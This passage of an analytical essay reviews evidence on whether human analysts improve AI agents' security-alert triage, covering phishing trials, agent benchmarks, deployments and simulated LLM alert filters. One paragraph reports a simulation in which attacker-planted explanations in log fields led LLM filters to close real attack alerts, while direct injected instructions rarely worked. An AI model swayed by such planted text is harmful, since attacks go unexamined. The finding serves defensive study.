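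Large adjustments tended to bring the largest improvements, while small ones often made forecasts worse. A planner probably needs a reason, such as a promotion, to change a forecast by half, but can cut one by 3% on a hunch. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and went in the wrong direction more often, which the researchers attribute to optimism. Jung and colleagues noted that website owners also misjudge planned surges in traffic, so an analyst can rely more on the date of a launch than on the marketing department's estimate of how many people will visit.

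This is the most encouraging evidence for the fourth premise. The planners knew about real events that the software left out, and the adjustments they made as part of their jobs improved the forecasts in most of the companies. The gain would have been larger if they had changed only the forecasts they had a particular reason to change.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer on merchants' power to override a software tool that recommended which products to stock. They found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, even though the merchants were experienced in their trade. Retailers have plenty of sales figures, so access to those figures alone evidently doesn't produce good overrides.

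Judges who set bail vary a great deal in how well they override an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who received a recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. A simple comparison of results would mislead, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. The researchers dealt with this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

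"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to striking events. Responders at Cloudflare were also tempted to react to striking events after the recent Aisuru attacks.

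On average, the judges' overrides do harm, but a court that abolished overrides for that reason would lose the benefit of the judges who override well. A security centre might likewise have two or three analysts whose overrides improve on the agent's decisions and a dozen whose overrides don't. To find out, it would have to score each analyst's overrides against what really happened, which is much harder for alerts than for sales.

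### Radiologists and evidence counted twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without predictions from an AI that had only the images. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not consistently improve them, even though the AI was accurate enough that they should have.

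Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the researchers' explanation that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. That AI is now several generations old, so its accuracy is out of date, but the radiologists' errors came from how people combine evidence, and a better model won't necessarily fix them.

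Counting shared evidence twice can reverse a decision. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of being an attack, and one log entry is ten times as common in attacks as in harmless activity. The agent reads the entry and correctly reports a 9% chance. An analyst then reads the same entry, treats it as new evidence and multiplies the odds by ten again, which gives 50%. On launch day, when the threshold for containment was 33%, this analyst would disconnect a server that should have stayed online.

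Amin and colleagues examine what happens when people always treat overlapping evidence as independent. The results depend on overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. When overlap is low, the person and the AI together beat either one alone, until the AI becomes capable enough to do better by itself. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, the two together are never the best choice; the person alone does best until the AI alone does better. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

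This is a theorem about an assumed error, not a measurement, but it helps explain when analysts could work well with an agent. An analyst's information overlaps little with the agent's if it comes from outside the telemetry, such as news of a postponed migration, and overlaps a lot if the analyst reads the agent's summary and then the log entries behind it. Reading the logs separately is still a good way to catch an entry the agent has misread. But if the analyst and the agent read the same entry and agree about it, they still have only one piece of evidence.

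### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Radiologists who underweight an AI's advice show a mild form of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's recommendation for one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In incident response, an analyst who lets an attack continue because the agent didn't flag it makes an error of omission, and one who approves the agent's recommendation to isolate a healthy server makes an error of commission.

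Aversion can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, used their authority to overrule it and were wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A company keeps an analyst in the decision to catch rare errors, but the analyst becomes less likely to catch each error as errors become rarer. The company may still be better off with the accurate agent, because fewer errors reach the analyst. Suppose one agent makes 100 errors and the analyst catches 60, so 40 get through. If a better agent makes 20 and the analyst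 catches only four, 16 get through. The better agent accounts for this reduction, and it is harder to justify having the analyst read every case to catch four errors.

Training may help people use advice better. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to error when using the advice. But they had volunteered, the scenario was hypothetical, and the researchers can't show that training caused the difference.

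*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. The studies disagreed about whether experts show automation bias, even among systems that did similar work and suggested a single answer for the person to accept or reject. Overloaded users sometimes deferred to the AI to save effort and sometimes stopped using it because it made the task more complicated. Nobody yet knows what determines which they do. Security analysts are often overloaded, so a security operations centre can't assume that its staff will rely on AI too much, or too little.

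### Average results for people and AI together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Only the second comparison tests complementarity, which is whether people and an AI perform better together than either does alone.

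Results varied widely around the average. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combining them also reduced performance on tasks that required a decision, as triage and containment do, whereas it tended to improve performance on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

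These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so their measurements of AI performance are out of date. Agents now do investigations that the systems in those experiments could not have attempted. If the pattern still holds, this progress weakens the case for human review, because agents outperform analysts on more and more alerts.

Many of the experiments also gave the person no facts that the AI lacked. They tested whether a second opinion on the same evidence helps, and *C* is zero or close to it in such a test. An analyst who knows about an unrecorded change does have extra facts. Newer work has started to study people in that position, and the results so far fit the older ones. Participants in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments had real private information but wasted much of it by averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's. They did better once someone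 showed them what the algorithm already used.

### Overrides that help, and what differs in security

The overrides that helped in these studies mostly rested on a specific fact that clearly mattered to the case, such as a promotion next week or, probably, a patient's use of blood thinners. Someone else can check such a fact, and it applies to few enough cases that the person leaves the rest alone. In security, a precise maintenance ticket comes close to this. Overriding an alert because "the IT department is always doing something at weekends" would be much like adding 20,000 visits to every forecast, since that reason applies to almost any Saturday alert.

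But attackers choose when to strike and what to imitate, whereas customers don't time their purchases to mislead a sales planner. The migration record in the bulk-copy example could therefore lose its value. An analyst whose overrides were nearly always right last year may be relying on an explanation that attackers have since learned to exploit. The evidence from sales and medicine probably overstates how long a good reason for overriding the machine remains valid.

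Feedback is also much worse in security. A sales planner finds out within weeks whether a promotion sold as much as expected. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may find out months later, when the intruder demands a ransom, or never. Analysts do learn about their false alarms, because someone usually investigates an escalated alert. Since they hear about false alarms more reliably than about missed intrusions, they learn to close more alerts, whether or not that is right.

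Attacks are also too rare to learn from quickly. An analyst who reads 20 alerts a day, 250 days a year, reads 5,000 a year. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, that analyst sees one every two years. An AI agent that passes on only suspicious cases would raise the share that are attacks. Staged attacks can provide some of the missing practice, because the company knows the right answer and can tell the analyst the same day. However, they cover only the attacks that the testers thought of. The company also has to stage some of them during real launches and migrations to find out whether its analysts dismiss attacks too readily at those times.

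Human knowledge may be more useful to an AI agent than it was to the formulas in these studies. Meehl's formula had no place for a broken leg, so someone who knew about it had to override the result. An analyst can tell an AI agent that the finance department has postponed its migration, and the agent can reconsider the alert with that fact included. The analyst then doesn't have to decide how much weight the fact deserves, which many people in these studies judged badly. The agent may also weigh it badly, and a false or outdated fact from an analyst can mislead it. A fair trial would give the same analysts the same facts, let them override the agent on half of the alerts and only inform it on the other half, and compare the costs.

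## What studies of security analysts and agents have measured

The people who overrode formulas in hospitals, shops and courts were not facing an attacker, but a few studies have now observed security analysts working with AI. Most compare analysts who have the AI with analysts who don't, so they measure what the AI adds to the analyst. Measuring what the analyst adds to the AI requires results for the agent alone.

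### A randomised trial with reported emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malware). Most of these reports are false alarms. In a random sample of 93 emails reported by Microsoft's own employees, expert graders found 11 to be malicious.

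Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to judge whether 25 emails were malicious. For each email, they had screenshots, the text, a list of links and cleaned copies of any attachments. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and they earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

The researchers randomly assigned each analyst to one of three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group first saw the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, and they were shown its verdict and a short explanation for every email. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

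The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. Bono created wrongly dismissed attacks by changing the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attaching an explanation that the agent had written for a similar but genuine message. Bono created false alarms in much the same way. Each analyst's 25 emails included one wrongly dismissed attack and one false alarm. Bono also told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

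| Email | Analysts' answer | Aware group | Control group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | No |
| Harmless, agent correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| Malicious, agent said harmless | Harmless (missed attack) | 46% | 17% | Yes |
| Harmless, agent said malicious | Malicious (false alarm confirmed) | 54% | 48% | No |

When the agent wrongly judged an attack harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. A company most needs its reviewers to avoid this form of automation bias, because an attack that both the agent and the analyst dismiss gets no further attention.

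The aware analysts could still partly distinguish attacks from legitimate emails. They flagged 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared but only 14% of the emails it had rightly cleared, compared with 83% and 35% in the control group. The standard measure *d′*, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their general willingness to raise an alarm, is about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the aware group. Most of the effect therefore looks like a reluctance to flag anything the agent had cleared, with only a small loss in the ability to tell attacks from legitimate emails.

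Some of the gap may also come from the order of the emails. The aware group always saw the wrongly dismissed attack after the emails the agent had flagged, whereas the control group could see it at any point. A comparison with the blind group would separate the two effects, but Bono breaks down the errors only for the aware and control groups.

The difference between 54% and 48% on false alarms could easily be chance. The aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group. Bono concludes from both results that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That is plausible, but each analyst saw only one invented false alarm, so the trial could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Analysts let about half of these false alarms through whether or not they had seen a verdict.

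### The 6.5-fold gain

Bono's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. When companies use the product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and analysts read only the rest. In the trial, the aware group read every email, so Bono calculated the figure afterwards as if they had read only the emails the agent flagged.

With 11 malicious emails in 93, an analyst without the agent reads about eight and a half emails for each malicious one. An agent that makes no mistakes reduces that to one. The gain is only 6.5 partly because the aware analysts took longer over each malicious email. Bono made the same calculation for the blind group, who had the shorter queue but saw no verdicts, and attributed 83% of the gain to the way the agent sorted the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. If 20% of emails were malicious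 and the agent were only 80% accurate, the gain would fall to 3.1, with the same split. Over all 25 emails, the aware group was not significantly faster than the control group.

Attacks found per analyst minute is a sensible measure for a manager deciding whether to buy the agent. It is little help in deciding whether to keep the analyst, because an agent that decides alone uses no analyst minutes.

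### What the analysts added to the agent

The trial had no group in which the agent worked alone, but its figures allow a rough comparison. On the real emails, the agent by itself found every attack and raised no false alarms. The aware analysts confirmed only 88% of its correct detections, so a company that relied on their judgment would have missed about one attack in eight.

Eleven malicious emails are far too few to show that the agent is perfect, and Microsoft's larger internal measurements put the figure closer to 80%. Suppose the agent flags 100 emails, 80 malicious and 20 harmless. At the rates Bono measured, analysts would reject about nine of the 20 false alarms and about ten of the 80 attacks. Under the trial's scoring, which counts a malicious email four times as much as a harmless one, the review would gain about nine points and lose about 40. It would break even only if a false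 alarm did slightly more harm than a missed attack.

Human review looks more promising for the emails that the agent closes. If five in every 100 are attacks, as Bono told the aware group, analysts who read all 100 would catch about three attacks and raise about 13 new false alarms. Not counting the time spent reading, that is roughly break-even if a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm, and worthwhile if it counts more than five times as much. Bono recommends that analysts not see these emails, because they agree with the agent so often and the reading takes so much time. That recommendation is open to doubt for a company that fears one successful phishing email far more than wasted hours.

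These calculations assume that the error rates for invented mistakes also apply to real ones, which may be wrong. Bono attached the invented mistakes to emails that the agent had found easy to judge. The agent's real mistakes probably fall on harder emails, where people also struggle. A borrowed explanation may also fit its email badly enough to reveal the mistake. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

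The trial's most important limit is that the analysts came from outside Microsoft, so they couldn't know whether an employee was expecting an invoice from a particular supplier or whether a strange survey really came from the personnel department. An analyst who knew such things might reject more than nine of the 20 false alarms and fewer of the real attacks. Because the trial leaves out the advantage that is supposed to justify human review, its results apply only to review by someone who has only the same evidence as the agent.

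Without the agent, analysts found 79% of the malicious emails, and on average 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. An agent that scores 80% on both measures finds about as many attacks and raises far fewer false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments found that adding a person tends to make results worse when the AI is better than the person, and this trial fits that pattern.

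### Agents without analysts

Tsegai and colleagues tested agents working without an analyst. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity through working log-search software. An agent starts with one alert, chooses its own searches, and either closes the alert or escalates it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

Each of five common agent designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest, which makes up to three searches and then decides, did best. The worst, which writes and answers its own checking questions before deciding, missed 70.2% and processed more than six times as much text per alert. Its self-checks changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 and introducing errors in 132.

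The agents missed many attacks because they treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five designs, they wrongly dismissed alerts 602 times, and in 211 of those cases no search had returned a single record. This habit is hard to notice because it usually does no harm. The agents also correctly closed 937 harmless alerts after finding nothing.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which uses three agents. The first gathers evidence and has to commit to a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The third decides between them, and can send the first agent back for more evidence. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model and the same searches, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of the total),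 of which about 12 were harmless.

It isn't clear that the challenge itself improved the results. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, removing the second agent barely changed the results, but removing the third and letting the challenger decide made them measurably worse.

The difference between the designs matters more for judging the value of human review than any single score. The simplest design missed 91 attacks, and AIDA caught 86 of them. A company that tested its analysts alongside the simplest design could have credited them with catching dozens of attacks that better software would have caught without them. To measure what analysts add, a company needs to compare them with a good agent rather than whichever agent it owns.

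The benchmark could either understate or overstate how well current AI performs. The main tests used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so the 40.4% reflects an older model. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy web server scanning, an early stage of an attack that is relatively easy to recognise. AIDA missed all three alerts from another kind of scan and one of the two in which an intruder gained administrator rights. These numbers are too small to establish a rate, but the last type is the most serious for a company to miss. In a second recorded scenario, with a wider range of attacks, AIDA missed one attack alert in 20.

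Attacks are also far more common in the benchmark than in a working security centre. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of the benchmark's harmless alerts. If only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks, a million alerts would contain 100 attacks. At the same error rates, AIDA would catch 97 of them and escalate roughly 11,700 harmless alerts. A person or other software would then have to sort the escalated alerts, and business context could help.

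The benchmark has no launches or mergers, and agents can't look up planned maintenance. Most of the harmless alerts were routine, such as successful logins to a mail server. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events stay ambiguous until someone establishes whether the organisation expected them. They suggest giving the agent tools to read records of changes and approved maintenance. Their results show how many mistakes a good agent leaves for an analyst to correct, but only for cases that can be decided from telemetry alone.

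### An agent in daily use at a university

The 14-month university study by Banstola and colleagues is the best record of analysts using an agent on live alerts. In its last four months, six experienced analysts could ask the agent to draft a ticket's closing report, and the researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), but agreed with its verdict on 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%. These figures differ because a closing report consists mostly of facts, such as addresses, device names and lookup results, and an analyst can copy these but still reach a different conclusion.

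An analyst who believes a wrong draft will reuse it as readily as a correct one, so reuse doesn't show that the agent was right. In Bono's trial, analysts accepted 46% of the wrong dismissals, and this measure would count each acceptance as a success. The university's analysts read the draft before deciding on a verdict, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation, and nobody checked the tickets afterwards. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have picked the ones they expected it to handle well.

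The analysts' use of the agent depended heavily on how easily they could check its work. In the first month they closed only three tickets with it, although the researchers considered its text accurate. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages where it had looked things up, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on almost half of all tickets. A screenshot proves only that the agent did the lookup, so it could still have looked in the wrong places or drawn the wrong conclusion.

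The pattern of disagreement is more revealing than the rate of reuse.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 of the agent's verdicts and made 34 of them less alarming. They reversed none of its 38 "harmless" verdicts. They removed the agent's recommended response on 34 tickets and never added a stronger one. The 38 harmless verdicts may all have been correct, but if the agent dismissed an attack among them, human review missed it, and Bono's results give some reason to expect such a miss.

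If the analysts added value here, they did so by clearing false alarms, and the 15 alerts about tunnels are the best example. The evidence is thinner for the seven tickets that the agent called malicious and analysts closed as harmless. The researchers found that the agent was clearly wrong on one of them, where it treated a malware sample cited in a rule's documentation as if it had been found on the machine. They considered the other six judgment calls. On another ticket, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from, and it turned out the agent had made it up. Analysts could catch those two mistakes by reading carefully, without knowing the university's plans.

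The three analysts who used the agent the most estimated that it saved them about 30% to 50% of their time. They based this on their own sense of how long the work takes by hand, and nobody timed them working without the agent.

### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts with AI were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. The Alliance, a non-profit industry body, tested the agent made by Dropzone AI. The study is no larger than Bono's trial but has received more publicity, and its main result is useful to vendors selling AI to security centres.

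In the study described in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), 148 people who work in security centres or incident response were randomly assigned to use either ordinary tools or the Dropzone agent. Each investigated two simulated alerts, the first about unauthorised access to a cloud storage bucket and the second about a burst of failed logins. Accuracy was 97% with the agent and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. The gains were 11 and 4 percentage points, or 13% and 5% in relative terms, and neither calculation gives 22–29%. The larger figures may come from a different measure of accuracy, but buyers should be wary of them until someone explains the difference.

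The vendor's role in the study is another reason for caution. *Beyond the Hype*, Dropzone AI's page about the study, says the Alliance "partnered with Dropzone AI" and also promises independent data with "no vendor spin". Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the product, which is a marketing question.

Random assignment still makes this decent evidence that the agent helped people with those two alerts. But the study had no group in which the agent worked alone, so the results don't show whether the analysts added anything to it. The two groups were also about equally confident in their findings. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that nobody relied on the AI too much, but an analyst who wrongly trusts an agent may feel as sure as one who has checked everything.

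### What analysts ask an AI to do

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) recorded how analysts used a chatbot at work. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts at the monitoring company eSentire sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts asked it to explain, analyse or write commands in 31% of the queries and to write or edit text in 22%, and 41% of interactions were one-off conversations. The analysts seldom asked it to decide whether something was an attack.

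Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use AI to understand evidence but make the decisions themselves. The study's set-up explains at least part of that result. The model, GPT-4, had no connection to eSentire's systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a strange command but had no information about the machine that had run it, so asking it for a verdict would have made little sense. The analysts were volunteers, a few of them sent a large share of the queries, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The study describes how analysts used the model but doesn't measure whether their decisions improved.

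Singh and colleagues suggest that investigation tools should favor showing analysts evidence over recommendations. In Bono's trial, analysts did worse on emails where they saw a wrong verdict with a plausible explanation. Showing them only the agent's evidence might keep most of the time savings without making them so reluctant to flag an attack. None of these studies tested that arrangement, but it is still worth testing.

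### What companies count

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Among practitioners, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past 12 months, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times.

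Those answers show that AI tools make mistakes and that people notice some of them. They don't include the total number of recommendations the tools made, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. The rise from 45% to 63% may partly reflect wider use, since the share of practitioners using AI in their security strategy grew from 50% to 78% over the same year.

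Among respondents, 49% were confident that AI could classify threats without a person and 37% that it could handle triage, but only 30% that it could confirm a threat is real and 29% that it could judge unusual behaviour. Bromiley, who works at Prophet Security, told Help Net Security in *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* that the tools are "weak at novel, context-dependent calls". These views fit the case for human review, but the survey measured confidence rather than performance. Practitioners could be right about where AI fails and still do worse than AI at the same tasks.

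Only 25% of the survey's respondents said that their organisation tracks recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, while 45% track savings in time and cost. A company that doesn't know how many attacks its AI misses can't tell how many of those its analysts catch. However, 41% run AI analyses in parallel with their older systems, which could provide this information if someone determined which verdicts were correct.

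### How far each comparison goes

| Source | What it compares | What it can show about analysts' value over an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bono | Analysts with and without an agent | An estimate, for analysts without business context and with invented mistakes |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Agents of different designs | How many mistakes remain to correct, but not whether analysts would correct them |
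| Banstola and colleagues | An agent's drafts and analysts' final reports | How often and in which direction analysts override, but not who was right |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Analysts with and without an agent | Nothing directly |
| Singh and colleagues | No comparison; a record of queries | Nothing directly |
| Bromiley | Practitioners' own reports | That people notice some mistakes, but not how many they miss or add |

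Neither these studies nor Kramer and colleagues' comparison of incident summaries compares the accuracy of analysts who have real business context with that of an agent denied it. A suitable trial would use a company's own analysts and calendar of launches and maintenance, and stage attacks during those events. Some alerts would go to the agent alone, some to the agent with an analyst who knew about the events, and some to an agent that could read the calendar. The third group would show whether the company needs the analyst or only the analyst's information.

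Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the agent alone misses 3% of attacks, about AIDA's rate, and adding analysts cuts that to 1.5%. If each group faced different attacks, the trial would need about 1,500 attacks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need fewer if every arrangement faced the same attacks. False alarms are much easier to study because a security centre produces thousands of them without anyone staging an attack.

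## Fewer false positives against missed attacks

The fifth premise is that the gain from human review outweighs the delay, the demands on analysts' attention and the missed attacks that come with it. An analyst who knows the business can help by rejecting a false alarm, which saves work and may keep a legitimate system online, or by noticing that the agent has closed an alert about a real attack. Analysts have far more chances to reject false alarms, because almost no alerts come from attacks. But the usual ways of removing false positives in bulk also remove some alerts about real attacks, so a shorter queue isn't a benefit in itself.

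### Why most alarms are false

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve, and that a useful detector may need an unattainably low one. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of attacks that raise an alarm and *f* the share of harmless cases that do. Then

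share of alarms that are attacks = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Only 0.8% of escalated alerts would be attacks at a base rate of 0.01% and the error rates of AIDA, the agent design from Tsegai and colleagues. Catching every attack would barely raise that figure. For half of the escalated alerts to be attacks, the false-positive rate *f* would have to be about 120 times lower.

False positives matter because analysts can read only a limited number of alerts a day. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* simulates a technology company with 200 employees, 26 types of attack and plenty of harmless activity that resembles them. Simple rules that match known signs of attack found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. Analysts who could work through only 100 false positives a day would have found 1% of the attacks. A better detection system, limited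 to ten false positives a day, found 62% of attacks at the company's original size and 32% after the company and its traffic grew tenfold.

The study is a preprint by a single author, Jérémy Canale, who also proposed the architecture it tests. All the results below come from simulated data, no analysts took part, and the simulated company faces dozens of attacks a day, so the direction of the effects is more credible than their size.

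### Benign triggers and exemptions

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. These answers can't show which error is more common, because practitioners routinely see false positives but learn of a missed attack only if something else reveals it.

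The interviews in the same study suggested that most false positives are benign triggers, which may also explain why studies disagree about how serious false positives are. Alahmadi and colleagues cite a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who count benign triggers as correct alarms can be satisfied with a tool even if they spend the day closing its alerts.

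A more precise rule doesn't remove a benign trigger, so the natural way to handle one is with business context. An analyst can use that context to close a single alert, or to write an exemption, such as "ignore this server during maintenance", that covers every future alert of the kind. The analyst at least looks at an alert before closing it, but nobody looks at exempted alerts, so an exemption also hides any attack that fits its terms. Some attackers take advantage of expected disruption, but an attacker can benefit from the exemption without knowing about the maintenance.

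Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with too many alerts, and warn that such habits create blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit. Canale's simulation illustrates the trade-off. One set of rules raised 4,310 false positives a day and found 69% of attacks. In a second version, software spent 12 hours learning which rules kept firing on harmless activity by particular people and machines, and exempted those combinations. False positives fell by nearly 99%, to 62 a day, but the share of attacks found fell to 60%, which means the exemptions hid about one in eight of the attacks that the rules had found.

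That trade is good for a team that can handle only ten false positives a day, because the share of attacks it finds rises from zero to 52%. Exemptions could do worse in practice, because nobody can be sure that an organisation's own learning period is free of attacks, and software that learns during an intrusion may exempt the intruder. The rules with exemptions also found 85% of the attack types that existed when Canale tuned them, but only 22% of ten types added later. Exemptions can't account for the whole drop, because the rules also predated the new types.

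When a team can't read every alert, an exemption helps if the exempted alerts are less likely to be attacks than the alerts analysts read in their place. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 alerts, ten of them from attacks, and a team has time to read 100, chosen at random. Without an exemption, it finds one attack on average. Suppose also that servers under maintenance produce 400 of the alerts, including one attack. If the team exempts those servers, it reads 100 of the other 600 alerts, which include nine attacks, and finds 1.5 on average. But if attackers time their work so that five of the ten attacks fall within the exemption, the average drops to 0.8. In this example, the exemption helps only if the 400 exempted alerts include fewer than four attacks. For a team with time to read all 1,000 alerts, the exemption can only cause missed attacks.

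### A language model as the filter

A language model can judge each alert separately, so it should distinguish attacks from harmless activity better than a fixed exemption does. Canale gave a model each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status. If the model labelled an alert benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it. The detection software had found 39 of the 73 attacks in a two-day simulation.

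| Filter | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 17 |
| The same small model, with limits on what it could close | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4, a more capable model | 3.3 | 12 |

Without limits, the models removed about 90% of the false positives and lost 31–44% of the detected attacks. An attack counts as lost only if the model closed all of its alerts. The small model closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, but it left another alert open for some of those attacks. These results come from one simulated period, and 39 attacks are too few for a precise rate.

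When Canale withheld the facts about people and machines, the small model caught about 15 of the 73 attacks instead of 22, a drop from 0.30 to 0.21. The model closed most harmless alerts with or without this context, but the context helped it leave attacks open. For instance, an emergency login looks more suspicious if the person isn't on call. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

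Context had the opposite effect earlier in the process, on the software that raises the alerts. Without the list of who owns which device, that software raised 51 false positives a day instead of 31 and found about the same share of attacks. It treated a person's account and laptop as unrelated and raised separate alerts for each.

Canale also simulated a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday. Together they raised the same software's false positives from 30 to 35 a day, and the share of attacks it found when limited to ten false positives a day fell from 49% to 44%. The test combined the three events, so it can't show the effect of the launch alone. It also didn't compare the software with and without a calendar of the events, so it can't show how much an analyst's knowledge of them would help.

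Attackers can supply false context, too. In the simulation, both models closed more attacks when attacker-controlled fields contained plausible explanations, but direct instructions to the models rarely worked.

Training can push a model further towards closing alerts. Canale trained a small model on labelled examples, after which it closed 36% of the alerts from attack types it had never seen. Further training with rewards raised that share in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. The rewards favoured closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. That may explain the change, but a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. People can face a similar incentive. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some security centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close.

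### Limits on what the model may close

Canale's remedy is a fixed policy, written in ordinary code, that determines which alerts the model may close. Alerts with rare and severe warning signs go straight to analysts, as do those with a risk score of at least 0.9. The model may close other alerts only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9.

Over three simulated periods, the detection software in this design found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 lost none of the remaining 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It lost four attacks in three further periods that Canale generated after settling the design.

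The policy explains only part of the improvement. The final design also had better detection software, which treats people and machines as more suspicious when they are connected to a suspicious one, so an attack usually raises several alerts. In the first three periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert open. With the same detection software but no limits, Gemini 4 missed four attacks instead of none, and false positives fell to 3.3 a day. The limits therefore prevented four of 127 attacks from being missed, but added about 2.5 false positives a day.

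This kind of policy also can't help with attacks that never raise an alert. In the first three periods, the design detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

### What a filter does to a queue

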